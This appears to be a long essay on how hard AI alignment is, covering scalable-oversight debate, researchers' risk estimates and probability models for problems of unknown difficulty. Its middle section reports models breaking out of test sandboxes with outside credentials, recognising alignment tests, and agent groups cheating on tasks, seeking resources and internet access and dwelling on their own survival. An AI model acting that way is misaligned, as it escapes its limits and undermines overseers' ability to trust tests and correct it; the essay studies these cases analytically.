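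In that strategy, the dishonest debater makes a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither debater can find. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one replies that an expert should be able to point to any real mistake. Irving says researchers still have no good solution. Making both debaters very intelligent does not by itself remove the difficulty, because even a superintelligence may be better at constructing an argument than at finding the flaw in one. Researchers cannot yet use current models to find out how serious this problem would be, because the models' debates break down after a few turns.

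### Solvable, but not with present methods

The best-known pessimists do not think alignment is impossible. In MIRI's essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that ordinary human science could overcome every difficulty he lists if people had a hundred years and could keep trying. Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, holds a similar view. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI says that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field’s current technical understanding or methods", but that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this.

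On Olah's scale, the difficulty these pessimists describe is closer to Apollo or P versus NP than to "impossible", with the added condition that the first attempt must succeed because everyone's life depends on it. A proof that alignment has a solution would hardly reassure them, because they already believe it has one.

Yudkowsky and Irving debated the question in August 2026 at ILIAD III, an alignment conference (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript: Yudkowsky & Irving debate scalable oversight*). To find their disagreements, each stated beliefs, and the other held a hand high or low to show how much he disagreed. Yudkowsky first said he expected aligning superintelligence to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signaled strong disagreement.

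Yet Irving has little confidence in AI companies' current plans, which are to give models good character, use AI to supervise AI, and monitor the results closely. He told 80,000 Hours that this could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. Researchers cannot yet prove that any current method of scalable oversight would work reliably, even in a simplified mathematical model. He and Yudkowsky therefore agree that the evidence falls well short of what is needed. They disagree about whether existing institutions, or slightly better ones, can produce the missing evidence. Irving has co-founded a research organisation, Resolution, to try to produce it.

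In July 2026, shortly before its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI decided to patch its systems and carry on training. That decision supports Yudkowsky's low opinion of institutions, but it is much weaker evidence about how hard the technical problem is.

Russell said in December 2025 that safe, aligned AI was possible, but that companies would not produce it without regulation because they "need to make the AI systems millions of times safer". He was comparing the risk from AI with the risk people accept from nuclear reactors. Reducing a risk from 10 percent to one in a hundred million, for example, would make it ten million times smaller. Greenblatt similarly thinks the risk depends a great deal on how hard people try.

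### What the probabilities measure

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board. In a November interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was more like 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly more than 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his message as a 50 percent chance of disaster if people press ahead as fast as they can.

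It is tempting to rank researchers by such numbers, but the numbers answer different questions.

| Researcher | Probability | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| David Dalrymple | 5% (July 2026) | Human extinction or similar disaster from AI |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 7% | Existential catastrophe from misalignment, if countries coordinate and invest heavily in safety |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
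| Paul Christiano | About 10% | AI takeover within one year |

Greenblatt's figure is for a world that tries much harder than ours does, so it doesn't show that he is more optimistic than Amodei. Christiano's figure depends partly on timing. He gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Someone who thought alignment was just as hard but expected superintelligence in 2040 would give a one-year risk close to zero.

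According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. He also thinks that no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence. He hopes that AI systems will work out the solution while they are rapidly improving themselves.

This does not mean that failure is more likely than success. Suppose three approaches each have a 40 percent chance of working. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 78 percent. If they all succeed or fail together, it is 40 percent. Irving's phase shift is a reason to fear that they would fail together, because it could defeat several methods at once.

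### Why the same results persuade some people and not others

Some of the most encouraging recent results come from Anthropic's tests of whether a model will misuse access it should not have. The testers put the model in a deliberately weak sandbox, an environment meant to seal it off. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, while Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1 percent.

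An optimist would call this steam-engine progress, because a developer found a fault, changed something and made the fault about twelve times rarer. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that in 96 percent of cases an early version considered that it might be in an alignment test.

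A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, and a well-aligned model might do so simply to be accurate. Even so, this makes good results less informative. For example, a well-aligned model might pass a test 95 percent of the time, and a misaligned model that suspects a test might pass 80 percent of the time. Someone who starts out 90 percent confident that a model is aligned should be 91 percent confident after it passes, and someone who starts at 20 percent should end up at 23 percent. Both updates are correct, but the two people still disagree almost as much as before.

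Now suppose the misaligned model cannot recognise the test, and so passes only 10 percent of the time. A pass should then raise the pessimist's estimate from 20 percent to about 70 percent. More tests of the first kind will do little to settle the argument if a misaligned model would pass them all for the same reason.

Pessimists and optimists can also interpret the same bad behaviour differently. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how groups of AI agents at OpenAI coordinated over the summer to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. The agents chose leaders, put pressure on one another and investigated their own mortality. Pessimists count this as confirmation of their long-standing prediction that capable agents would seek resources and try to preserve themselves. An optimist can point out that people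 discovered the agents and shut them down, and that developers learn from survivable failures like these.

In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil agreed on more than Patel had expected. One key disagreement that remained was how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice, given that future ones will far outnumber humans and be more cognitively powerful. Optimists think models will probably stay nice, but pessimists think a bad system willing to wait would act as nice as a good one for as long as people could switch it off.

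Three kinds of observation could separate these views. First, testers could compare how a model behaves when it suspects a test with how it behaves when it has no reason to. If misconduct were equally rare in both cases, that would weaken much of the case that models behave well only when they think they are being tested. The tests would need to closely resemble real work, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

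Developers could also test whether more training on long tasks makes models more likely to seek power and hide their goals, as Hubinger's third danger implies. If models with ten times as much of this training were no worse, as measured by methods that can detect hidden goals, he would have reason to lower his largest estimate. If these tendencies rose steadily with training, that would count seriously against the view that good character will last.

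Finally, researchers could publish predictions of how often the next model will misbehave in situations its training did not cover. If alignment carries over from one generation to the next, the optimists' predictions should be more accurate. A long run of accurate predictions would strengthen their case, though Irving could still object that every model in the run was less capable than the people checking it.

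## How can the chance of success be estimated when difficulty is unknown?

Researchers have worked on alignment for about twenty years without solving it. Some take this as a sign that no solution exists, while others think serious work has barely begun. We can calculate how much a given amount of failure should change someone's opinion, though not what that opinion should have been to start with.

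Statisticians call a belief before new evidence a prior, and the revised belief a posterior. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the belief is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if the belief is false.

### A letter in a desk

Psychologists have studied how people revise their hopes during a search that keeps failing. In one problem from *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994), there is an 80 percent chance that your assistant put a letter in your desk. The desk has eight drawers, all equally likely to hold it. You open four and don't find the letter. How likely is it that the letter is in the desk, and how likely is it to be in the fifth drawer?

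*Diminishing Hopes*, a page on the mathematics website Cut the Knot, calculates this using odds. The odds that the letter is in the desk start at 4 to 1. Finding four drawers empty has a probability of one half if the letter is in the desk and is certain if it isn't, so the odds halve to 2 to 1, a probability of 67 percent.

There is also a shortcut. Imagine that the desk has two more drawers, both locked, and that the letter is in one of them whenever the assistant has left it elsewhere. All ten drawers are then equally likely. After n empty drawers, 10 − n remain, and you can open 8 − n of them, so

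chance that the letter is in the desk = (8 − n)/(10 − n)

chance that it is in the next drawer = 1/(10 − n).

| Empty drawers so far | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Each empty drawer lowers the chance that the letter is in the desk but raises the chance that it is in the next drawer. After seven empty drawers, the searcher should be much less confident that the letter is in the desk, but more hopeful about the next drawer than at any earlier point.

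Most people don't see this without help. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students two equivalent problems, one about the desk and one about waiting for a late-night bus that may have stopped running. Only 12 students got the direction of both changes right, and none got the numbers right. In about two thirds of their answers, students kept one of the two chances fixed. Some insisted that the letter still had an 80 percent chance of being in the desk, however many drawers were empty. Others kept the chance for each drawer at 10 percent and subtracted 10 points from the total for every empty one. After seven empty drawers, that gives 10 percent instead of the correct 33. Several students compared the search to a lottery or a series of births, where earlier results carry no information about the next one.

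A researcher could misjudge alignment either by staying just as confident after every failed approach or by losing too much confidence after each one.

The chance of finding the letter in the next drawer rises only if the searcher remembers which drawers were empty. Falk and colleagues also consider an absent-minded professor who immediately forgets which drawers she has searched and may open the same one again. Each failed try lowers both the chance that the letter is in the desk and the chance that it is in the drawer she opens next. After seven failed tries, the first is 61 percent and the second is less than 8 percent. A research field that doesn't publish its failures is in much the same position.

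A searcher can also look in the right drawer and miss the letter. If that happens half the time, the chance that the letter is in the desk is still 67 percent after searching all eight drawers once without finding it. Mathematicians have missed results this way. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried approaches similar to the one Claude used to find a faster algorithm for 3SUM.

### When nobody knows how large the search is

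Researchers rarely have a list of drawers to search. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Global Priorities Project, 2014) proposes a way to estimate the chance of success without one. Its examples of such problems include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values. We may not know the cost of solving these even to within a factor of ten, whereas we could estimate fairly well the cost of giving every child a laptop.

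Cotton-Barratt assumes that each problem has a difficulty D, the total effort at which somebody solves it, and that less effort achieves nothing. Since we don't know D, we need a prior for it. If we are unsure even of its rough size, the prior should be spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude. He approximates this with a log-uniform prior, under which D is equally likely to fall within each doubling of effort between a lower limit x and an upper limit y.

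On a logarithmic scale, this prior is a flat box that runs from ln x to ln y. Its width is ln y − ln x, or ln(y/x), and its total area must be 1. The chance of success by effort z is the share of the box to the left of ln z:

chance of success by effort z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

For illustration, suppose that alignment would take between 1,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. The chance of success is one third by 10,000 researcher-years and two thirds by 100,000. Each doubling adds about 10 percentage points, whether it takes the total from 1,000 to 2,000 or from 400,000 to 800,000, so each extra researcher-year adds less than the one before.

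If the effort so far, z, has failed, we cut off the part of the box to the left of z and rescale the rest. The chance that the next doubling of effort succeeds is then ln 2 / ln(y/z), as long as the doubling stays inside the box. In the example, this chance is 15 percent after 10,000 years without success and 30 percent after 100,000, because fewer possibilities remain.

The rise depends on the upper limit, and somebody who is completely ignorant of a problem's difficulty has no basis for choosing one. Cotton-Barratt therefore also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, had used it to forecast when researchers would have a clear path to AGI. After z fruitless years, the chance that the problem is still unsolved at some larger total t is

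(z/t)^α,

where α is a positive number that controls how quickly the chance shrinks. The chance that the next doubling succeeds is 1 − 2^(−α), however much effort has already failed. With α = 0.15 it is about 10 percent, and with α = 1 it is 50 percent. Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating α from problems that people have solved in the past, but thinks it may be easier to come up with a sensible width for the box.

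### Allowing for no solution

Under a Pareto distribution, somebody eventually solves the problem if work continues, because the chance that it remains unsolved, (z/t)^α, shrinks towards zero as t grows. Under the box, success is certain once effort reaches y. A reader of the Global Priorities Project post asked how long to practise a levitation spell from Harry Potter before it works. Cotton-Barratt replied that he had assumed the task was possible, and that anyone who doubts this should multiply the chance of success by the probability that the task is possible.

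The probability that alignment has a solution should fall as more work fails to find one. Suppose we start out 70 percent confident that a solution exists, or odds of 7 to 3, and keep the limits of 1,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years.

1. If there is a solution, 10,000 fruitless years have a probability of two thirds. If there is none, failure is certain.
2. The odds are therefore multiplied by two thirds and become 14 to 9, so our belief that a solution exists falls to 61 percent.
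3. If a solution exists, the next doubling finds it with probability 15 percent.
4. The overall chance for the next doubling is 61 percent of 15 percent, or about 9 percent.

The same steps give the other rows of this table.

| Fruitless researcher-years | A solution exists | Next doubling succeeds | Next single year succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70% | 7% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10,000 | 61% | 9% | 1 in 76,000 |
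| 100,000 | 44% | 13% | 1 in 530,000 |
| 500,000 | 19% | 19% | 1 in 1.8 million |

The second and third columns follow the same pattern as the chances for the desk and the next drawer. The last column has no counterpart in the desk example, because every drawer takes the same effort to open, while each doubling takes twice as much as the one before. The next doubling can therefore be more promising than the last even though an extra researcher is worth less than before. Whether to continue also depends on what success would be worth.

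Failure is weaker evidence against a solution than many people expect. Even 100,000 fruitless years would divide the odds that one exists by only three. Someone who began 95 percent sure that a solution exists would still be 86 percent sure, and someone who began at 30 percent would fall to about 13 percent. Most of their disagreement would come from their priors, and they would need other evidence to settle it, such as the impossibility arguments.

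The upper limit matters too. If we raise it from a million to a billion researcher-years, the chance of success in the next doubling after 10,000 years falls from 9 percent to 4 percent. With a Pareto distribution that starts at 1,000 years and has α = 0.15, which has no upper limit, the chance falls over time, from 7 percent at the start to 6 percent after 10,000 years and 5 percent after 100,000. A rising chance of success is therefore encouraging only if there is a reason to believe in the limit that produces it.

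Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* applied a related method to AGI, using only the history of AI research up to the end of 2020. His central estimate started from a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible. He then treated each percentage increase in researcher-years or computing power as another trial that might succeed, which gave an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036. He deliberately left out evidence about how close researchers were to AGI, and said people should use it to revise the result. Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down, shows how far direct evidence about progress can move people from such a starting point.

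### How much tractability can vary

Funders who want to do the most good often compare problems by multiplying their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Tractability is how much of a problem people can expect to solve with a given proportional increase in effort. Someone might argue that a problem 300 times as important as another should get only three times as much money, because it is a hundredth as tractable.

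Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, replies that such a large difference in tractability is rare. His baseline is a problem that one doubling of effort has a 10 percent chance of solving. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort, for the same chance. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than that. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would almost certainly be solved by one doubling, and important problems that easy seldom stay unsolved for long. He concludes that most problems lie within a hundredfold range of tractability.

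The log-uniform model supports the lower end of this range. If each doubling of effort added only 1 percentage point to the chance of success, the prior would have to cover a hundred doublings, so the hardest plausible case would need about 10^30 times as much effort as the easiest. Few people are that uncertain about the difficulty of a problem they believe has a solution.

Kwa also cites data on mathematical conjectures, which suggest that people prove a roughly constant percentage of them each year while the number of mathematicians grows exponentially. We would expect this if each doubling of effort had a similar chance of success. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures listed on Wikipedia, of which 60 had been settled. A rate of 1 percent a year fitted reasonably well, but they had too little data to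 distinguish it from several other patterns. The list probably leaves out many conjectures that mathematicians settled within a few years, because those never became famous. Hisano and Sornette estimated a 41 percent chance that somebody would solve P versus NP by 2024, and it is still open.

When a commenter asked Kwa whether he was assuming his conclusion, he replied that he assumes only that a problem's tractability changes little as more people work on it, and that the hundredfold range follows from this. He allows three exceptions, each of which could apply to alignment.

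- The next doubling may be unusual. Cotton-Barratt's example, in a comment, is the search for a COVID vaccine. An increase from $1 million to $2 million would obviously not have produced one and distributed it to billions of people, but an increase from $100 billion to $200 billion might have. If alignment needs at least 100,000 researcher-years, a doubling from 10,000 to 20,000 will not solve it, though it could still attract more people to the work.
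- The problem may have no solution. If we gave alignment only a 10 percent chance of being solvable at the start of the worked example, the next doubling after 10,000 fruitless years would have about a 1 percent chance of success, which is the bottom of Kwa's range. Anyone more pessimistic than that is outside it.
- Nobody may have a plan of attack. Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that physicists at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to begin. A commenter noted that MIRI had said much the same about the core of alignment.

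Of these, it is hardest to judge whether anyone has a plan of attack, because people can disagree about what counts as one. For example, debate between AIs is a plan with a known flaw that nobody has fixed.

### Why a single best guess misleads

finm (2024) warns in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* that people who replace all this uncertainty with one number can greatly overestimate the difference their own work will make. Suppose that a field has done 10,000 researcher-years of work, you are certain that the problem takes 15,000, and your group can add 6,000. The field then succeeds only if your group helps, so your group appears to contribute the whole value of a solution. But under the prior in the worked example, those 6,000 years have only about a 6 percent chance of solving the problem.

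The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If your best guess were 50,000, the same 6,000 years would seem worthless, even though they would still have a 6 percent chance of success. A best guess helps you choose the middle of a prior, but people who care about small chances of a very large benefit also need to know how wide the prior should be.

### Where the models fail for alignment

In these models, failure counts as evidence only because people would notice success. Cotton-Barratt states this condition, and alignment may not meet it. Suppose researchers recognise only half of the solutions they find. After 100,000 years without a recognised solution, we should then put the probability that one exists at 61 percent instead of 44, partly because somebody may already have found it. Mistaking a failed method for a solution is more dangerous than overlooking a real one. A developer who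 believes a model is aligned may stop looking for faults, just as someone who finds a convincing forgery in the second drawer will stop searching for the real letter.

Effort is also hard to count. By one rough count, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. If that number had grown by 21 percent a year until then, the total effort would be about 3,500 researcher-years. In the worked example, that gives a 66 percent chance that a solution exists and an 8 percent chance that the next doubling finds it. The total could be much larger if it included the engineers who train chatbots to follow instructions. But because the scale is logarithmic, even a twofold error in the count has a small effect. If the true total were 20,000 researcher-years instead of 10,000, the chance that a solution exists would be 57 percent instead of 61 percent.

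A change in who is working on the problem matters more. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August and failed, though it made progress on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". At a rate of 1 percent a year, the chance of a proof within the next three months was about a quarter of 1 percent. But on 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines long, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers.

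Kwa had named the Riemann hypothesis as an extremely difficult problem that people would have a good chance of solving with a thousand times the resources. The case fits his argument, but it also shows that 167 years of human failure implied little about what AI could do. AI could likewise make past failures in alignment research a poor guide to future success, although no proof checker can yet confirm that a system is aligned.

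Difficulty may also change while people work. The Riemann hypothesis has stayed the same since it was posed in 1859, but alignment researchers need methods that work on systems more capable than today's. If each generation of AI needs new methods, the difficulty can grow as fast as the effort.

Alignment may also be many problems rather than one. In later work, Cotton-Barratt considers fields made up of many separate problems, whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude and whose benefits are unrelated to difficulty. In such fields, each doubling of effort solves a similar number of problems and brings a similar benefit, so progress is steadier than on one large problem. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of drug research in the United States, where the number of new drugs approved has grown only about linearly with time while spending has grown exponentially. Much alignment work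 resembles this, since a method that makes chatbots less likely to flatter people is useful even if the other problems remain unsolved. But if one unsolved fault is enough for a superintelligence to cause a catastrophe, success depends on solving the hardest problem, and progress on the easier ones gives little information about how much work remains.

The models also don't include a deadline. Suppose the field in the worked example has 10,000 researcher-years behind it and adds 2,000 a year. If somebody builds a dangerous system in five years, researchers have time to double their total effort once, which gives them a 9 percent chance of success. If it takes twenty years, they reach 50,000 researcher-years and their chance is about 21 percent. The probability that a solution exists is 61 percent in both cases, so one can consistently think, as Yudkowsky does, that alignment is probably solvable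 and that people will probably fail to solve it in time.

Doubling the staff would bring the field to 20,000 researcher-years in two and a half years instead of five, but only if the extra people can work in parallel. Some research cannot be divided, because researchers have to finish one experiment before they know what the next should be.

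## When is a problem that may be unsolvable worth pursuing, and when should an approach be dropped?

In the earlier example, a field that had worked on alignment for 10,000 researcher-years without solving it had a 9 percent chance of succeeding if it doubled its total effort. Whether that chance is worth pursuing depends on how valuable a solution would be, what the work costs and what else the researchers could be doing.

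### How doubt affects the value of work

Work on a problem that has a probability p of being solvable is worth "exactly p times" what it would be worth if the problem were known to be solvable, as Cotton-Barratt wrote in a comment on the Global Priorities Project post.

The benefit of the work should be multiplied by the chance that a solution exists, but the resources it uses should not, because they are spent either way. Suppose a project uses 1 unit of resources and would bring an average benefit of 10 if a solution were certain to exist, for a net gain of 9. If the chance that one exists is only 5 percent, the average benefit is 0.5 and the project loses 0.5. Someone who multiplied the net gain by 5 percent would get 0.45 and carry on. They would carry on however small the chance was, because a positive number multiplied by any probability above zero is still positive.

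The rule also omits whatever the work achieves without solving the problem. Cotton-Barratt agreed with a reader that success isn't always all or nothing. If the same project also made chatbots less likely to cheat, and users gained 2 units from that, the project would gain 1.5 units even at 5 percent. A partial result can also do harm if it gives a developer the confidence to build something dangerous.

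Learning that a problem has no solution can be valuable too. Suppose a company plans to build a system that will cause a loss of 100 units if nobody can align it. A study has a 2 percent chance of proving that nobody can, and the company would cancel the system if it saw the proof. The study is worth 2 units before its costs, even if it has no chance of finding a solution. If the company would ignore the proof, the study would prevent no loss. Ellen proposes spending a few million dollars to investigate whether safe AGI is impossible, and the case for doing so depends largely on whether anyone with the power to stop AGI development would act on the answer.

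### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

If solving alignment would save everybody's life, its value can seem to justify almost any amount of work. Critics often object that this reasoning resembles Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should live as if God exists, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice, however small the chance of receiving it. By the same logic, anybody could justify any project by promising a large enough payoff.

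Yudkowsky (2013), in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, accepts the objection when the whole route to a good outcome has a tiny probability and somebody uses the size of the payoff to end the discussion, but not when one person contributes a small share of a large effort that has a reasonable chance. In the earlier example, a single researcher-year had about a 1-in-76,000 chance of success, while the whole doubling had a 9 percent chance. The work would not get done if everyone refused to take part because their own share was tiny.

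No sharp boundary separates a small chance from a tiny one. One commenter on the essay would usually ignore a one-off probability of 0.1 percent, but thought 10 percent was much too high to leave out of a major decision. So the objection has force against someone who gives alignment a one-in-a-million chance of being solved and wants to work on it anyway. Few alignment researchers think the odds are that low.

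People can also make up a tiny probability to avoid a problem. Yudkowsky retells a story in which the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility". Asked what he meant, Fermi said ten percent. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Yudkowsky himself objects that nothing in the physics of the time made a chain reaction unlikely, so Fermi had no good reason to go as low as ten percent.

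Listing many steps that must all go right, and leaving out the alternatives, easily produces a low estimate of the chance of success. If ten steps each have a 70 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that all of them succeed is below 3 percent. With five independent routes of that kind, the chance that at least one works is about 13 percent.

Yudkowsky adds that if one plan has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, another plan probably has a larger chance of doing as much good. Any project should therefore be compared with the alternatives. In 2024 MIRI wrote that policy and communications would probably be a higher priority for it than research, though it planned to continue all three.

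### A stopping rule

A project worth starting can stop being worth continuing as failures accumulate. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2015) study this in *Contests for Experimentation*, using a standard economic model of research on a problem that may be unsolvable. Work costs c per year. If a solution exists, work brings a breakthrough worth V at an average rate of λ per year; otherwise it achieves nothing. The current probability that a solution exists is p.

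1. In a short time dt, the work costs c dt. It brings a breakthrough with probability pλ dt, so its average benefit is pλV dt.
2. The work is worth doing as long as pλV is greater than c.
3. Failure can only lower p. Once the work has stopped being worthwhile, more failure cannot make it worthwhile again.

The best policy, as Halac and colleagues show, is therefore to stop for good when the belief falls to

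p = c/(λV).

After t years of work without success, the odds that a solution exists are the starting odds multiplied by e^(−λt).

Suppose we start at 50 percent, a breakthrough would take ten years on average (λ = 0.1), V is 100 and c is 1. We should stop when the probability falls to 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, which takes ln(9)/0.1, or about 22, years. If V is 1,000, we should stop at 1 percent, after ln(99)/0.1, or about 46, years. Each further tenfold increase in V adds about 23 years, so even a V of one million justifies only about 115 years. Very high stakes are a reason to pursue an approach for longer, but we should still stop eventually if V is finite.

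Stopping at the right time can still mean missing a solution. In the 22-year case, if a solution exists, the researchers have a one-in-nine chance of giving up before they find it. They accept this risk because searching for longer would, on average, take more effort than it is worth.

The starting belief also matters. A commenter on the Global Priorities Project post imagined an engineer considering a prize for a bridge design that may be impossible. The engineer starts out 25 percent confident that the design is possible, and expects that confidence to fall below 10 percent after a certain amount of fruitless work. With the same λ, it takes 11 years to fall to 10 percent. The engineer should consider this before starting, because the most likely result of trying is to spend those years without success.

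The speed of an approach has a less obvious effect, which the table shows with the starting belief kept at 50 percent, V at 100 and c at 1.

| Average time to a breakthrough, if one is possible | Years of work before stopping |
|---|---|
| 50 years | 0 |
| 20 years | 28 |
| 10 years | 22 |
| 2 years | 8 |
| 1 year | 5 |

The approaches that deserve the longest trial are fairly slow ones that are just fast enough to be worth the money, because faster ones soon show whether they work and slower ones are not worth starting. Alignment researchers rarely say how soon they would expect results if their approach were right. Without that estimate, nobody can tell how much five years of little progress should count against the approach.

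Researchers should also reopen the question when λ, V or c changes. Suppose they drop the approach in the example at 10 percent, and AI research assistants then make breakthroughs ten times as frequent. The stopping point falls to 1 percent, and the approach is worth pursuing for another 2.4 years.

Results may also arrive late. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) study investors who race to innovate but learn the results only after a delay. Without the delay, investment stays constant until the belief reaches a threshold, then stops permanently. With a long enough delay, investment declines, pauses and resumes. One reason to pause is that finished work may turn out to have succeeded. A method that developers build into this year's model may show its faults only in next year's, and until then it can make sense to neither expand nor drop the approach.

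### A search that never ends

The stopping rule treats a problem as having only one approach, which either works or doesn't. Most research fields have many approaches, and ruling one out can make the others look better, just as finding one desk drawer empty makes it more likely that what you're looking for is in one of the others. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2025) shows that the best strategy may then be to keep searching forever.

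After Alphonse Laveran found in 1880 that a parasite causes malaria, researchers could search soil, water, birds and insects for the way it spreads. Failing to find the parasite in soil was a reason to doubt that their methods could detect it at all. But if the methods worked, the parasite was more likely to be in one of the remaining places. Ronald Ross showed in 1897 that mosquitoes carry it.

In the model, the possible projects lie along a line from 0 to 1, with the cheapest first, and their cost rises without limit towards the end of the line. With probability p, exactly one project will succeed and bring a benefit of v. Every project is equally likely to be that one. If researchers have searched a fraction s of the line without success, the average benefit of searching a little further, per unit of length, is

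pv/(1 − sp).

This grows as s grows. Suppose p is 0.5, v is 100 and the cost per unit of length is 10/(1 − s). Suppose also, for simplicity, that the researchers plan only one round ahead. They first search 80 percent of the line, because projects beyond that point cost more than their average benefit of 50. If they find nothing, the chance that a solution exists drops from 50 percent to 17 percent, but the average benefit of the remaining projects rises from 50 to 83. That makes it worth searching another 8 percent of the line, then another 0.8 percent, and so on without end, though the total searched never passes 89 percent.

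Benkert and Letina prove that this holds in general, even for researchers who plan all their rounds in advance. If there were a last round, the researchers would search up to the project that was barely worth its cost. Failure would then raise the value of the next project above its cost, so they would want another round.

They conclude that outsiders should be cautious about ending a project, since apparent stubbornness can be a rational response to failure. They criticise the suggestion that researchers set an "alarm clock" for giving up, and recommend watching how the intensity of the search changes over time. In their model, a long-running search should be very small.

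The conclusion holds only if staying in business has no fixed cost. In the example, the third round nets about 0.02 units, compared with a prize of 100. An institute with rent to pay would have closed by then, but a few people thinking about the problem in their spare time could continue indefinitely.

The reason an approach failed also affects how promising the others look. In the malaria case, finding no parasite in soil made it more likely that mosquitoes carried it, because it had to be somewhere. Alignment methods, however, may share a weakness. If Irving is right that several of them could fail at once when AI passes human ability, the failure of one should lower people's hopes for the rest.

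### A bad idea or a hard problem

When an approach has not worked so far, researchers often cannot tell whether it is wrong or whether the problem is so hard that even a correct approach would take a long time. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) works out the best policy in that situation.

In Wu's model, a researcher pays a fixed cost to think of a new approach, which has a known chance of being valid. Work on a valid approach brings success quickly if the problem is easy and slowly if it is hard. Work on a flawed one never succeeds. If the researcher knows how hard the problem is, the best policy is to give each approach the same amount of work and never go back to it. If the difficulty is unknown, the best policy is different:

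1. Work on the first approach up to some limit.
2. Think of a second approach, and work on it up to the same limit.
3. Go back to the first approach, and divide the time between the two until both reach a higher limit.
4. Only then think of a third, and continue in the same way with rising limits.

In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75 percent chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. Success comes twice as fast if the problem is easy. By the time the researcher leaves the first approach, the chance that it is valid has fallen to 41 percent and the chance that the problem is hard has risen to 60 percent. After the second approach fails for just as long, the chance that the problem is hard is 69 percent. Slow progress on the first approach is now more likely to be due to the problem's difficulty, so the chance that the first approach is valid rises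 to 43 percent.

The first approach's expected rate of success has barely changed, because a hard problem takes longer to solve even with a valid approach. But the expected rate for a new approach has fallen by about 7 percent, and thinking of one costs money, so returning to the first approach is now the better choice.

In Wu's model, a researcher never stops looking for new approaches if a hard problem can still be solved. After enough work without success, the most likely explanation is that all the existing approaches are flawed. Work on a flawed approach gives no information about the problem's difficulty, so the researcher's estimate of the difficulty moves back towards its starting point, and a new approach seems worth its cost again. If "hard" means impossible, the researcher tries only a limited number of approaches, but keeps working on those because work is free in the model. If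 researchers had to be paid, the work would eventually end.

Alignment may be impossible, so Wu's result doesn't justify an unlimited search for new ideas, but it is a good reason to revisit old ones, such as the 1982 algorithm behind Claude's method for 3SUM. Anyone who drops an alignment method should therefore record how much work it received and what went wrong, and leave code that someone else can run.

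Wu also examines a researcher who bears the cost of finding new approaches but shares the reward with an investor. This researcher tries too few approaches and spends too long on each. Alignment funders may face the same problem, because a researcher who changes direction can lose a year of publications. Funders could help by paying for that year.

### Why early deadlines may deserve extra weight

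A field may not get 22 years, because somebody could build a dangerous system first, and nobody knows when that might happen. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that researchers should give early dates more weight than their probability alone would justify. If the deadline comes early, researchers will have done less work by then, so an extra year of work adds more to the chance of success.

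He compares two scenarios by multiplying three ratios:

value of work for the early scenario ÷ value of work for the late one
= (how likely the early one is ÷ how likely the late one is)
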